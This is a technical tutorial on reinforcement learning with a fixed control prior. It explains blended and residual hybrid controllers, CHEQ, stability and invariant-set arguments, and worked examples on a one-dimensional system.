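# Reinforcement learning with a fixed control prior: building, testing and judging hybrid controllers that use ensemble Q-learning

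## What a hybrid controller is and what "safe" can mean for it

A hybrid controller uses two sources of action to control a machine or process. The first is the control prior ("the prior"), a fixed controller that an engineer designed in advance and that works adequately but not optimally. The second is the learner, a reinforcement-learning policy that improves by trial and error. A rule combines their two actions into the single action that the machine carries out. Because the prior already works adequately, the machine can perform tolerably from the start, and with the learner it may eventually perform better than it would with the prior alone.

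The hard part is deciding how much of the action the learner should supply. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (CHEQ; Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) trains several value estimates side by side and gives the learner less control wherever they disagree. CHEQ is the main worked example below. Papers on hybrid controllers tend to describe them as safe, or safer, but the word covers claims that need quite different evidence. Distinguishing these claims takes a few ideas from control theory and reinforcement learning.

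### Feedback, stability and invariant sets

A feedback controller measures the state of a system, computes an action from it, applies the action and measures again. A thermostat does this with room temperature and a heater. One of the simplest useful rules is to push toward the target in proportion to the distance from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses such a rule as its prior. The rule has three fixed gains, one per direction, and brings a robot's gripper from 5 cm above the goal to the goal in about ten time steps.

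Stability describes how a system behaves after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, while one balanced on top of an upturned bowl rolls away. A resting point is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also settles back onto it. To prove this without tracing every possible path, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest at the resting point and falls along every trajectory. Energy works for the marble in the bowl because friction keeps reducing it as the marble rolls.

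An invariant set is a region of states that the system never leaves once it has entered. A marble in a bowl stays there if it has too little energy to reach the rim, so the states in the bowl below that energy form an invariant set. Invariant sets matter because a system that obeys a limit now may still break it later. A car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit it yet, but it can't stop in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes it the central point about limits that some permitted states lead to a later violation whatever action is taken, so a guarantee has to rest on an invariant set that lies inside the limits.

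### Reinforcement learning, as far as it matters here

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a reward at each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition rule under which the next state depends only on the current state and action (and chance). The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the learner searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation,

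Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. The value of an action now should match the reward it brings plus the discounted value one step later.

A critic is a neural network that estimates Q, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of that equation. An actor is a second network that outputs the action, and training shifts it toward actions that the critic estimates to have high Q. Where data are sparse, those estimates may be badly wrong, but the actor is still trained on them. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) trained the critic alone for a while before updating the policy, because they worried that a poor critic would spoil a good starting policy.

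Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the algorithm underneath CHEQ. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, added to the reward a bonus for randomness (entropy), scaled by a temperature α, so that the actor tries many actions and does not settle early on one. In the common version with two critics, each critic trains toward the target

y = r + γ[min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′|s′)],

with both Q-values taken at the next state and action. The minimum guards against overestimates, and the logarithm carries the randomness bonus. SAC is also "off-policy": it stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them again and again, including transitions that some other controller helped to produce. A hybrid controller needs that property, since for much of training the prior is responsible for a good part of what the machine does.

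### Why neither half is enough alone

Learning from scratch is slow. Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that even relatively simple tasks can require millions of steps of data. Results can also vary enormously between runs. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) cites such variation across 100 training runs on one simulated walking task, which differed only in their random starting conditions. When reward comes only on success, the learner may never get a reward to learn from. In one of Silver and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to push a slippery block to a target. After a million steps of learning from scratch, the robot did not touch the block at all.

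Algorithms have improved in the several years since such results, but Schoellig and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, still call actor-critic methods that work without a model of the system "extremely data hungry" and list the guarantees of this whole class as "none intrinsic". Exploration means trying actions with unknown consequences, which on hardware leads to collisions. Even in simulation, on Cramer and colleagues' racing task, plain SAC learned to drive fast but kept leaving the track throughout training.

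A hand-designed controller has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its designer can write it down, analyse it and often prove things about it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts from a simple stabilising controller because it is easier to certify than a high-capacity one. But a hand-designed controller has no way to cope with effects its designer did not model, such as contact and friction. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a real robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. The hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials when the standing blocks were aligned, but only 2 out of 20 when they were misaligned. With a learned correction added, after under three hours of training, the same controller succeeded in 15 out of 20 misaligned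 trials. Twenty trials on one task is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The two forms

There are two standard ways of joining the actions. In the blended form,

executed action = (1 − λ) × prior's action + λ × learner's action,

where λ, the learner's weight, runs from 0 (prior alone) to 1 (learner alone). In the residual form,

executed action = prior's full action + learner's correction,

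and a careful designer puts a bound on the correction. Suppose the prior's steering command is 0.2 and the learner's is 0.6. Blending with λ = 0.25 gives 0.3. In the residual form the learner would have to output 0.1 to reach the same command, and the 0.2 from the prior is there whatever the learner does.

A learner in the blended form can take over completely, whereas in the residual form it can remove the prior's influence only by cancelling it. Cramer and colleagues note that in the residual form, a prior at full strength may also treat the learner's correction as a disturbance and work against it.

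### A short history

Silver and colleagues and Johannink and colleagues independently developed the residual form in 2018, and both used a fixed rule for adding the two actions. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues used the blended form and let the weight vary. They wrote λ for the strength of the prior, which makes the learner's share 1/(1 + λ), and raised λ when the critic had just predicted badly. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, treated both actions as probability distributions and combined them so that the less uncertain one has more influence. CHEQ (2024) measured uncertainty by how much its critics disagreed and gave the learner the current weight as an input.

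None of these designs has displaced the others. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the plain residual form, adding a learned input to a classical controller so that the learner explores around a working control loop from the first episode. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) blends the classical controller with the learner, using a weight that starts mostly on the classical side and shifts toward the learner over training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) tests the residual form beside a controller that fits neither form, in which the learner rescales twelve of the prior's gains, each by at most a factor of about two in either direction.

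### Three claims under one word

The most modest safety claim is that the learner breaks a stated limit less often while it trains. Each episode in which it breaks the limit is a training failure. The evidence is a count of these failures over several random seeds, compared with counts for the learner alone and the prior alone under the same limit and number of steps. Cramer and colleagues make this comparison for CHEQ. Over ten seeds on one track, their fastest-learning version left the track fewer than 20 times per training run on average, which is a good result but still includes failures. Even a record with no failures would be limited evidence, because a controller that fails in 3 per cent of episodes still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing a hundred independent episodes without a failure.

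Stability is a property of the whole control loop, and counting episodes cannot establish it. It takes a proof, which needs a model of the system, a bound on whatever the model leaves out, a bound on what the learner can contribute, and a region of states in which all of this holds. Johannink and colleagues state that their hand-designed part gives stable error dynamics for the robot "if the learned controller is neglected", so the result does not cover the robot in operation, when the learned controller is active. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) correctly accounts for the learner. It places a hard bound on the learned policy and chooses the classical controller's gains to outweigh the worst disturbance plus the most that the policy may add. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports that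 its bounded correction leaves a robot's normal performance intact in tests, and it is suitably restrained in claiming no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

Guaranteed constraint satisfaction is the claim that the system never breaks its limits. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety: a design may encourage the system to respect a limit (through a penalty in the reward, for example), ensure that it does so with a stated probability, or ensure that it does so at every step. Only the third can be called "guaranteed" without a qualifier. It requires an invariant set inside the limits, a bound on disturbances, and a mechanism that prevents any executed action from taking the system out of the set, often a separate safety filter that checks every action. Brunke and colleagues add that guarantees can come only from the assumptions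 built into the problem, so it helps to read the assumptions before the theorem.

Neither stability nor staying within limits guarantees the other. A lift that overshoots its floor by a metre and then settles is stable, but it may have hit the buffer on the way. A car that weaves forever between the lane markings stays within its limits but never settles.

The shift from one safety claim to another usually comes from an assumption about the prior. Rana and colleagues write that their method "ensures safe exploration", and they support this by explicitly assuming that hand-designed controllers avoid risk and keep the robot safe. That seems a reasonable working assumption for a slow robot with a cautious controller. But it is also most of what a safety argument would have to prove, because falling back on the prior helps only in states from which the prior can still return the system to safety.

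### A small system for later calculations

Those states form the recoverable set: the states from which the prior, given full control, can still keep the system within its limits. A one-dimensional system is enough to compute it exactly. Let

next x = 1.2x + u,

with an actuator that can supply any u between −1 and 1. With no control, x grows by 20 per cent a step, like the lean of a pole that nobody is balancing. The prior is u = −0.7x, clipped to the actuator's range.

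While |x| is at most 1/0.7, about 1.43, the clipping has no effect and next x = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The state halves at every step. For larger positive x the prior is stuck at −1, and next x = 1.2x − 1. This leaves x = 5 exactly where it is, since 6 − 1 = 5. Everywhere else in the clipped range, subtracting both sides from 5 gives

5 − next x = 1.2 × (5 − x),

so the distance from 5 grows by a fifth each step, on whichever side the state happens to lie. Starting below 5, the state moves down until it enters the halving region. Starting above 5, it runs away. Negative x behaves as the mirror image. The prior therefore brings the system back to zero from every |x| below 5 and from nowhere else. Within that range |x| itself is a Lyapunov function, and every interval from −c to c with c below 5 is invariant under the prior.

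No other controller would do better, because −1 is already the strongest push available, so the actuator's limit sets the boundary. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves a continuous-time counterpart, that no bounded input can stabilise a one-dimensional system from every starting point if the system is unstable without control.

Recovery also slows near the edge. The prior needs seven steps to reach the halving region from x = 4, and twenty from 4.9. If the stated limit is |x| ≤ 8 and the system sits at 6, it is well inside the limit and the prior has full control, but the state still moves to 6.2, 6.44, 6.73 and so on, and breaks the limit on the seventh step.

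Giving the learner a small weight does not ensure safety near the edge either. Suppose that at x = 4.9, λ is only 0.1 and the learner outputs +1. The blended action is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, and the next state is 5.88 − 0.8 = 5.08, which is outside the recoverable set. A handover, which returns all control to the prior, now comes too late. At x = 1, the same weight and learner action lead to a next state of 0.67, which is harmless. Cramer and colleagues saw a similar problem in racing when they ran trained controllers on tracks the learner had never seen. A few runs failed, 3 in 100 for one version of CHEQ and 5 in 100 for another. In those runs, the critics' disagreement did trigger a handover, but the prior could not get the car through the situation it was already in.

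## Choosing the prior and the rule that joins the two actions

A prior in a hybrid controller must give sensible actions in more states than one used alone. When a prior is used alone, the system mostly reaches states that the prior's own actions lead to, and its designer can tune it for those. In a hybrid controller, the learner will also take the system to other states. The prior's actions there matter because its output is part of the blended action whenever λ is below 1, and control may be handed to it at any moment. A path-following controller that gives no output once the vehicle has strayed too far from the path would fail this requirement, even if it follows the path well.

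### Hidden memory

Cramer and colleagues assume that the prior does not change over time and has no internal state, so it always produces the same action for the same measured state. The learner needs this because the prior is part of its environment. If the prior has a memory that the learner can't observe, the same measured state and action can lead to different next states depending on that memory, and the problem is no longer a Markov decision process.

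Many industrial controllers have such a memory. An integral term, the "I" in a PID controller, adds up past errors to remove a steady offset. For example, the prior for the small system in the previous section, next x = 1.2x + u, could be changed to u = −0.7x − 0.1S, clipped to ±1, where S is the running sum of x. This prior still brings small disturbances back to zero. But if the learner has full control and holds x at 0.5 for 100 steps while the prior keeps calculating in the background, S reaches 50, so the integral term alone is −5. When the prior takes over, it outputs −1 for the next five steps, and the state moves from 0.5 to −0.4, −1.48, −2.78, −4.33 and −6.20. The last value lies outside the recoverable set, although the state was well inside it at the handover.

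The usual remedy is to freeze or reset the sum whenever the prior is not controlling the system. Giving the learner S as an extra input would also restore the Markov property, but it would not reduce the violent push.

### The racing prior

The prior in CHEQ's racing task has no memory. It steers with the Stanley controller, named after the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge:

steering angle = heading error + 0.5e / (v + 1),

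where e is the front axle's distance from the centre line in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. A car one metre off the line gets a correction of about 3.2 degrees at 8 m/s, but only 1 degree at 28 m/s, where a sharp turn of the wheels would be dangerous.

The prior sets a target speed of 0.4 times the radius of the bend ahead, up to 8 m/s. It then applies throttle or brake in proportion to the difference between target and actual speed. At the target speed, sideways acceleration (v²/radius) peaks at 3.2 m/s² in a bend with a 20 m radius. This is about a third of gravity and leaves a comfortable margin, which helps explain why the prior is safe and slow.

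The gain on this speed difference is 0.25 up to 8 m/s, then falls linearly to 0.05 at 28 m/s. The prior never aims for more than 8 m/s, so the reduction has no effect when it drives alone. Cramer and colleagues added it for cases where the learner hands over a fast car in a bend and hard braking could make the situation worse. At 28 m/s with a target of 8 m/s, the reduction lowers the raw brake command from 5 to 1. If the brake saturates at 1, both commands produce full braking, so the brake's range is worth checking before copying the design.

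Softer braking also needs more track. The prior completed all 100 test runs on unfamiliar tracks when it drove from the start, but it could not recover in the few cases where CHEQ's learner handed it a car already in trouble. Testing a prior from its own starting positions therefore gives little evidence of whether it can take over mid-manoeuvre. A better test would start it from states recorded while the learner was driving and count how often it recovers.

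### What the learner faces in each form

In the residual form, the learner acts on a system that the prior is already controlling. Suppose the prior is again the simple u = −0.7x and the reward is highest at x = 1. Holding the state there takes a total action of −0.2. The prior supplies −0.7, so the learner has to supply +0.5 to cancel most of the prior's action. If the designer has limited the correction to 0.3, the learner can hold the state no closer to x = 1 than 0.6.

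The integral term makes the conflict worse because the prior's push keeps growing until x returns to zero. A constant correction therefore has no lasting effect. Cramer and colleagues trace this problem to 2021 work by Ranjbar and colleagues on contact-rich robot tasks.

One solution is to add the correction to the prior's target instead of its output. The integral action then helps the learner, because if the learner moves the target to 1, the prior brings the state to 1 and holds it there.

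The blended form removes the conflict by reducing the prior's weight as λ rises. At λ = 1 the learner outputs −0.2 and the prior does not oppose it. But the prior's corrective gain shrinks to 0.7 × (1 − λ), which is 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 0.14 at λ = 0.8. With a gain of 0.14, a deviation grows by 6 per cent a step unless the learner helps correct it. The learner's correct action also depends on λ, even when the state and the goal stay the same. To hold x = 1, it must output +0.3 at λ = 0.5 and −0.2 at λ = 1. This is why CHEQ gives the learner the current value of λ as an input.

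### What blending does to the learned policy

Cheng and colleagues proved two results about the blended form. With λ as the learner's share, the blended action is the u that minimises

λ(u − learner's action)² + (1 − λ)(u − prior's action)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the blending formula. (The original scales distances by the exploration noise, which does not change the answer.) Blending therefore has the same effect on the executed action as a penalty for deviating from the prior, and the penalty is heavier when λ is small.

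The equivalence takes the learner's action as given, so it doesn't imply that training on the penalty would work as well as blending. Cheng and colleagues tried training on the penalty in a cart-pole task, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The reward was lower than with blending, and the variance stayed high. Pre-training the learner on the prior had the same two drawbacks.

The other result concerns variance and bias. A learner estimates its policy gradient from a limited number of trajectories, so runs with different random draws produce different policies. Multiplying a random quantity by λ multiplies its variance by λ², and the fixed prior adds no variance, so a quarter of the variance remains at λ = 0.5 and 4 per cent at λ = 0.2. This calculation assumes the same gradient noise and learning rate with and without the prior. As Cheng and colleagues point out, it applies to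 the policy and not to the reward, so λ = 0.5 will not necessarily cut the variance of lap times to a quarter.

Blending biases the executed action toward the prior. Suppose the prior outputs 0.2, the best action is 0.6, and the learner has found that best action without accounting for the blending. At λ = 0.5, the machine executes 0.4. In general, the executed action misses the best one by (1 − λ) times the prior's own error, so a poor prior with a large share does lasting damage.

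Cheng and colleagues state this bound in terms of total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to actions. Their proof has a gap because it averages the two policies' probabilities, as if a coin toss decided which controller acts, whereas the hybrid averages the actions themselves. If the prior always outputs 0 and the best policy always outputs 1, an even blend always outputs 0.5. The blend never chooses the best action, so its total variation distance from the best policy is 1, the maximum, which exceeds the bound of 0.5. The bound does hold for the distance between actions, which is the version a designer needs.

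A learner can also avoid part of the bias by training on the effects of its own output. In the example above, it can learn to output 1.0, which makes the executed action 0.6. But if the best action were 0.9, it would have to output 1.6, which is outside an output range of ±1.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, giving the learner a small share of the action worked best. They ran each fixed weight six times, and the best values correspond to λ ≈ 0.2 on the cart-pole and λ ≈ 0.17 on a car-following task. Larger shares led to high variance and poor reward, and smaller ones constrained the learner too much. The cart-pole prior came from a model with errors of about 60 per cent in mass and length, so it can make sense to give a quite crude prior most of the weight. However, that prior could already balance the pole, and the experiments did not establish how bad a prior can be before it stops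 helping.

### How good the prior has to be

Recent work on robots is relevant to that question, but many residual systems from 2025 and 2026 use a frozen neural network as the prior instead of a classical controller. Some use behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy human demonstrations. Others start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Neither has the analysable structure of a classical controller, so the safety argument that relies on a well-understood prior doesn't apply.

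*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, called ResFiT. The base policy plans a chunk of several actions, and a small learned policy corrects it at every step. The learner receives the base policy's current action along with the camera images and joint positions, and the critics score the sum of the two actions. A policy that acts in chunks has a memory, since its current action depends on when the chunk began. Giving the learner that action probably makes up for some of this.

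ResFiT trains several critics, as CHEQ does, but uses them to reduce value overestimates rather than to set a weight. It limits risk by keeping the corrections small. Ankile and colleagues trained ResFiT directly on a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands, rewarding only success.

A reward of that kind makes the quality of the base policy important. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) reports little measurable gain from residual learning when the base policy succeeded in fewer than about 20 per cent of trials, and consistent gains above about 50 per cent. Its explanation is that the base policy has to reach relevant states often enough for small corrections to make a visible difference. *HandelBot* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a piano-playing robot. Across all its songs, learning on top of a refined trajectory scored better than learning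 on top of the original simulation-trained policy, which scored better than learning from scratch.

These percentages are not a general law, and the work that reports them says as much. Two other systems improved base policies in the range between them:

- *CANDO* (2026) raised average success on four real two-armed tasks from 40 to 87.5 per cent, after only 20 training episodes per task. With 20 test trials per task, that is 70 successes out of 80 against 32. A simpler variant of the method managed 69, so the refinement that gives *CANDO* its name made a difference of one trial. Objects also stayed in fixed positions, which leaves open how far the learned corrections generalise.
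- *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trained the correction entirely in simulation. Average success on five real tasks rose from 42 to 76 per cent without any reinforcement learning on the real robot.

The learned correction of Johannink and colleagues helped with misaligned blocks even though their hand-designed controller initially succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Success rate is probably a rough measure of what matters, which is whether the prior gets close enough for good and bad corrections to earn different rewards.

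Human help can supply some of that experience. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person steps in to correct the robot while it trains, and the finished system succeeded in every trial on three of five tasks. ResFiT and a plain residual version of *Res-HIL* had little or no success on the same tasks after ten minutes of training. Ten minutes is a short training time, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast the methods learn than of how well ResFiT would eventually perform.

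The learner can also use information that the prior lacks. *ForceRFT* (2026) feeds wrist-force measurements to a learner that adjusts the base policy's movements while the robot is still executing an action chunk. It succeeded more often than the base policy alone on plug insertion, ring-on-peg assembly and whiteboard wiping. Other tasks include a decision that can't be expressed by adding two actions. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), the learner corrects a conventional controller's movements as the robot slides a book onto a shelf, and also decides when to release the book.

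### Correcting the target of an autopilot

Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, apply the idea of correcting the prior's target to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. At each step the learner either leaves the autopilot's targets alone or shifts one of them: airspeed by 2 m/s, altitude by 10 m or heading by 3 degrees. The learner never moves the control surfaces directly. The autopilot has integral terms, so it violates CHEQ's assumption that the prior has no memory, but it always stays in the loop, so those terms don't build up while another controller flies the aircraft.

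Over 20 simulated flights of 45 to 60 seconds, the autopilot alone had a mean path error of 338.6 m. The mean fell to 88.8 m with a simple Q-learner choosing the shifts, and to 44.8 m with a version that also predicts the effect of each shift and filters out risky ones. But both learners had a median error of 0.8 m, compared with 170.7 m for the autopilot. Two flights in severe wind, on which the simple learner went far off course, account for about 95 per cent of the difference between the learners' means.

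The comparison with the autopilot was uneven, because both learners kept learning during the test flights and had a hand-written helper for managing the aircraft's energy that the autopilot lacked. The autopilot alone held airspeed best on all 20 flights, with an error of 10.5 m/s against 15.2 m/s for the better learner. It also followed the path best in a separate set of eight-second flights, with a mean error of 0.87 m against 1.17 m. The evidence supports a benefit on long flights in strong wind, but with less accurate airspeed control, and so far only in simulation.

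### Matching the form to the task

| Task | Suitable form | Grounds | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior is nearly right, and the remaining errors are small and local, as in assembly | Residual, with a bound on the correction | Johannink and colleagues; *ForceRFT* | Whether the bound leaves room to overcome the prior's resistance |
| The prior is a frozen, pre-trained robot policy | Residual, with the policy's current action as an input to the learner | Ankile and colleagues; *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* | How often the policy succeeds, or comes close, without help |
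| The prior has integral action or must remain the only controller of the actuators | Residual on the prior's target | Iscan and Temiz (simulation only) | Which other quantities get worse when the target moves |
| Data are scarce, runs vary widely, and the prior already does the job | Blended, with a small fixed λ | Cheng and colleagues | How far the prior is from the best behaviour, since that sets the bias |
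| The best behaviour is far from the prior's, as in racing | Blended, with λ able to reach 1 | Cramer and colleagues | Whether the prior recovers from states that the learner reaches |

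## What stability the hybrid keeps from the prior

A proof that the prior stabilises a system covers only the prior acting alone. Once a learner supplies part of the action, the proof needs another step, which is usually to treat the learner's output as a disturbance. Engineers already design controllers to withstand unpredictable wind and friction, as long as they know how strong these can get, and they can treat a learner with a bounded output the same way.

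Rearranging the blended form makes the argument exact:

executed action = prior's action + λ × (learner's action − prior's action).

The first term is the controller the engineer analysed, and the second is a disturbance no larger than λ times the biggest gap between the two actions. If the prior can tolerate a disturbance of that size, the loop stays stable whatever the learner does, even early in training when its actions are close to random. In the residual form, the disturbance is the correction, and the designer has chosen its bound.

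The bound is the only assumption the argument makes about the learner. It therefore has to cover the worst possible learner at every step, so the weights it permits tend to be small.

### Weight limits for the small system

The system from the first section, next x = 1.2x + u with the prior u = −0.7x clipped to ±1, is simple enough to calculate how small. For positive x, the worst learner always outputs +1. Ignoring the actuator's limits for now, the blended form gives

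next x = 1.2x − 0.7(1 − λ)x + λ = (0.5 + 0.7λ)x + λ.

The state settles if the factor on x is below 1, which means λ is below 5/7 (about 0.71). It settles at λ / (0.5 − 0.7λ) rather than zero because this learner always pushes on the state. For λ = 0.2, that value is about 0.56.

The actuator's limits cut the permitted weight in half. Above x = 1.43 the prior's command is stuck at −1, and the blended system becomes

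next x = 1.2x − (1 − λ) + λ = 1.2x − 1 + 2λ.

This equation has a resting point at x = 5 − 10λ, and a state beyond it runs away. For λ = 0.2 the resting point is at 3, so with the worst learner the system returns only from states below 3, instead of below 5. As λ rises, the settling point moves outward and the resting point moves inward, until they meet at x = 1.43 when λ = 5/14, or about 0.36. Above that weight, the worst learner can drive the system away from any starting state. At λ = 0.5, which the first calculation allows, a learner stuck at +1 takes the state from 0 to 5.71 in eleven steps.

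Part of this loss arises because the calculation clips the prior's command to ±1 before blending it. If the software instead blends the raw command −0.7x and clips only the total, the limit on the weight rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that limit, the system still returns from every |x| under 5.

The order of clipping and adding matters for the residual form too. If the software adds a correction of at most 1 to the prior's raw command, the worst case is next x = 0.5x + 1, so a state that starts with |x| at or below 2 stays in that range. If the software clips the prior first, a correction of +1 cancels a prior command clipped to −1, leaving next x = 1.2x, and x grows without bound.

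| | Actuator limits ignored | Prior clipped, then combined | Combined, then clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended: λ must stay below | 5/7 | 5/14 | 5/9 |
| Residual: correction must stay below | no limit | 5/7 | 5/2 |

These limits are a calculation for this one system, not a published result. They also cover only stability, and keeping |x| at or below 1 against the worst learner requires λ to be at most 0.29.

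Changing the weight λ from step to step does no extra harm in this system while λ stays below the limit, because the worst next state grows with λ. But CHEQ lets λ rise to 1. At high weights the disturbance argument no longer applies, and CHEQ's stability depends on what the learner has learned and on λ falling soon enough.

### The 2019 stability theorem

Cheng and colleagues proved a general version of the argument for the blended form. They start by splitting the system into a part they know and a part they don't:

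ds/dt = As + Ba + d(s, a),

where s is the state measured from the target and a is the action. The terms As + Ba are a linear model of the known dynamics near the target. Everything the model leaves out goes into d, including nonlinear effects and physics that nobody has modelled.

The prior comes from H-infinity control, a design method that chooses feedback gains to minimise the worst amplification of any disturbance on its way to the errors that matter. The method also produces a matrix P, and V(s) = sᵀPs serves as the Lyapunov function. With the blended action inserted, its rate of change satisfies

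dV/dt ≤ −sᵀWs + 2sᵀP[d + λB(learner's action − prior's action)],

where W is another matrix that comes out of the design. The first term pulls V down and grows with the square of the distance from the target. The second term can push V up, but it grows only in proportion to the distance, provided that the model error d never exceeds some bound m and the gap between the two actions never exceeds some bound g. Far enough out, the square wins. V must fall wherever

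|s| > (2/σ) × (‖P‖m + λ‖PB‖g),

where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of W and ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector.

By the theorem, the state moves into a region around the target and stays there. The region is smaller when the learner has less weight, the model is better or the prior is more robust. It does not shrink to a point, even at λ = 0, because the model error remains. Cheng and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the best behaviour usually differs from the prior's and too small a region would prevent the learner from finding it.

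The bound m is the hardest assumption to justify. It has to hold for every state in the region and every action the learner might take there, but d consists of what the designer could not model. An engineer can measure the model error on recorded data, but that data will include few of the strange actions an untrained learner takes. The bound g is easier to justify, because clipping the learner's output enforces it as long as the state stays in a bounded region.

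The theorem is also slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that the state never leaves a ball of the given radius once inside, but the proof shows only that V decreases while the state is outside that ball. This guarantees that the state stays within a level set of V that contains the ball, once inside it. The level set is an ellipse (or its higher-dimensional equivalent). If V weights one direction 100 times as heavily as another, the smallest such ellipse reaches ten times as far as the ball in the lightly weighted direction. A designer who needs a numerical bound on the state should therefore use the ellipse.

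According to the theorem, the state converges from anywhere in the region where the prior is stabilising, but a state that starts near the edge can leave that region before V has brought it inward. In the small system, a learner with a weight of 0.1 reduces the safe starting range from 5 to 4. The largest ellipse that fits inside the region is also a sound choice for the set of starting states.

### How far the experiments support the theorem

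The theorem applies to one of the three tasks Cheng and colleagues tested, the cart-pole. The prior for this task is an H-infinity controller designed on the crude model mentioned earlier. The learner could apply any force between −10 and 10, and the reward penalised the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the centre. For each fixed weight, the system moved to a region around the upright position and stayed there throughout training. The region was smaller when the prior had more weight.

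This agrees with the theorem but tests it only weakly. The plotted regions show the largest deviation in any training episode. They shrink as predicted, but checking their size against the prediction would require a value for m. Reward was highest at λ ≈ 0.2, so on this task a weight small enough to keep the pole near upright was also good for learning.

The car-following task used GPS recordings of cars driving in a chain along eight miles of public road. The controller set the acceleration of the fourth car of five in ten-second episodes. Its prior is a bang-bang controller, which always accelerates at 2.5 or brakes at 5, depending on a weighted sum of distances and speeds. This prior has no matrix P and no robustness guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to it. The best weight, about 0.17, is evidence about reward and variance, not stability. The same is true of the results from the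 third task, a racing simulator with a PID-like prior.

Cheng and colleagues also let the weight vary with the critic's prediction error. The proof still holds, because the same V works for every λ. But when the prediction error is zero, their formula gives the learner full control of the action. Only the bound for λ = 1 then holds throughout, and it may be too large to be useful.

### Two stabilising controllers can fail together

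The disturbance argument does not depend on what the learner has learned. In a system with more than one state variable, we cannot improve on it just by showing that the trained learner and the prior each stabilise the system alone, because a blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable.

Blending two stabilizing controllers can produce an unstable one. Suppose a system has two state variables and its next state equals the action, so next x = u. The prior sends (x₁, x₂) to (4x₂, 0), and the trained learner sends it to (0, 4x₁). Each controller alone brings every state to zero within two steps. For example, the prior takes (0, 1) to (4, 0) and then to (0, 0). But an even blend sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 2x₁), which has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and starting from (1, 1) the state doubles at every step.

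For a general weight λ, the eigenvalues are ±4√(λ(1 − λ)), which exceed 1 in size whenever λ is between about 0.07 and 0.93. As the weight rises gradually from 0 to 1, the loop is therefore stable at both ends but unstable over most of the range between them. Tests at only the two ends would miss this instability, so a hybrid controller also needs tests at intermediate weights.

Switching between the controllers fails too. If they alternate from the state (0, 1), the state goes to (4, 0), then (0, 16), then (64, 0), because each controller moves it to where the other will amplify it. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) warns of the same problem within a single learner, where frequent policy changes can make the state grow without bound even if every policy is stabilising. Its algorithm updates the policy by a fixed rule to keep the state bounded.

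Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that two feedback gains can each have a finite cost while their average has an infinite one, so the set of stabilising gains is not convex. The result applies to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem with linear dynamics and a cost that is quadratic in state and action, when there are three or more state variables.

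The same work also shows that gradient descent on the gains still reaches the best controller in this problem if it starts from a stabilising one and takes small enough steps. Learning can follow a curved path that stays inside the set of stabilising gains, whereas changing λ moves the hybrid along the straight line between two controllers, and that line may leave the set. The result applies to linear systems with exact or well-sampled gradients and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

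A Lyapunov function V that both controllers share rules out the failure. Switching is harmless because V falls whichever controller acts. If V is also bowl-shaped and the next state depends linearly on the action, blending is harmless too, because the blended action leads to a point between the two controllers' next states, where V is no higher than at the worse of the two. In the example, no such function exists. V = x₁² + cx₂² falls under the prior only if c is above 16, and under the learner only if c is below 1/16.

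### Learning which certified controller to use

A learner can exploit a shared Lyapunov function by choosing among several controllers prepared in advance, as Perkins and Barto (2003) proposed. They designed these controllers with Lyapunov methods so that switching among them in any order is safe. Almost any learning algorithm can therefore make the choices and explore freely.

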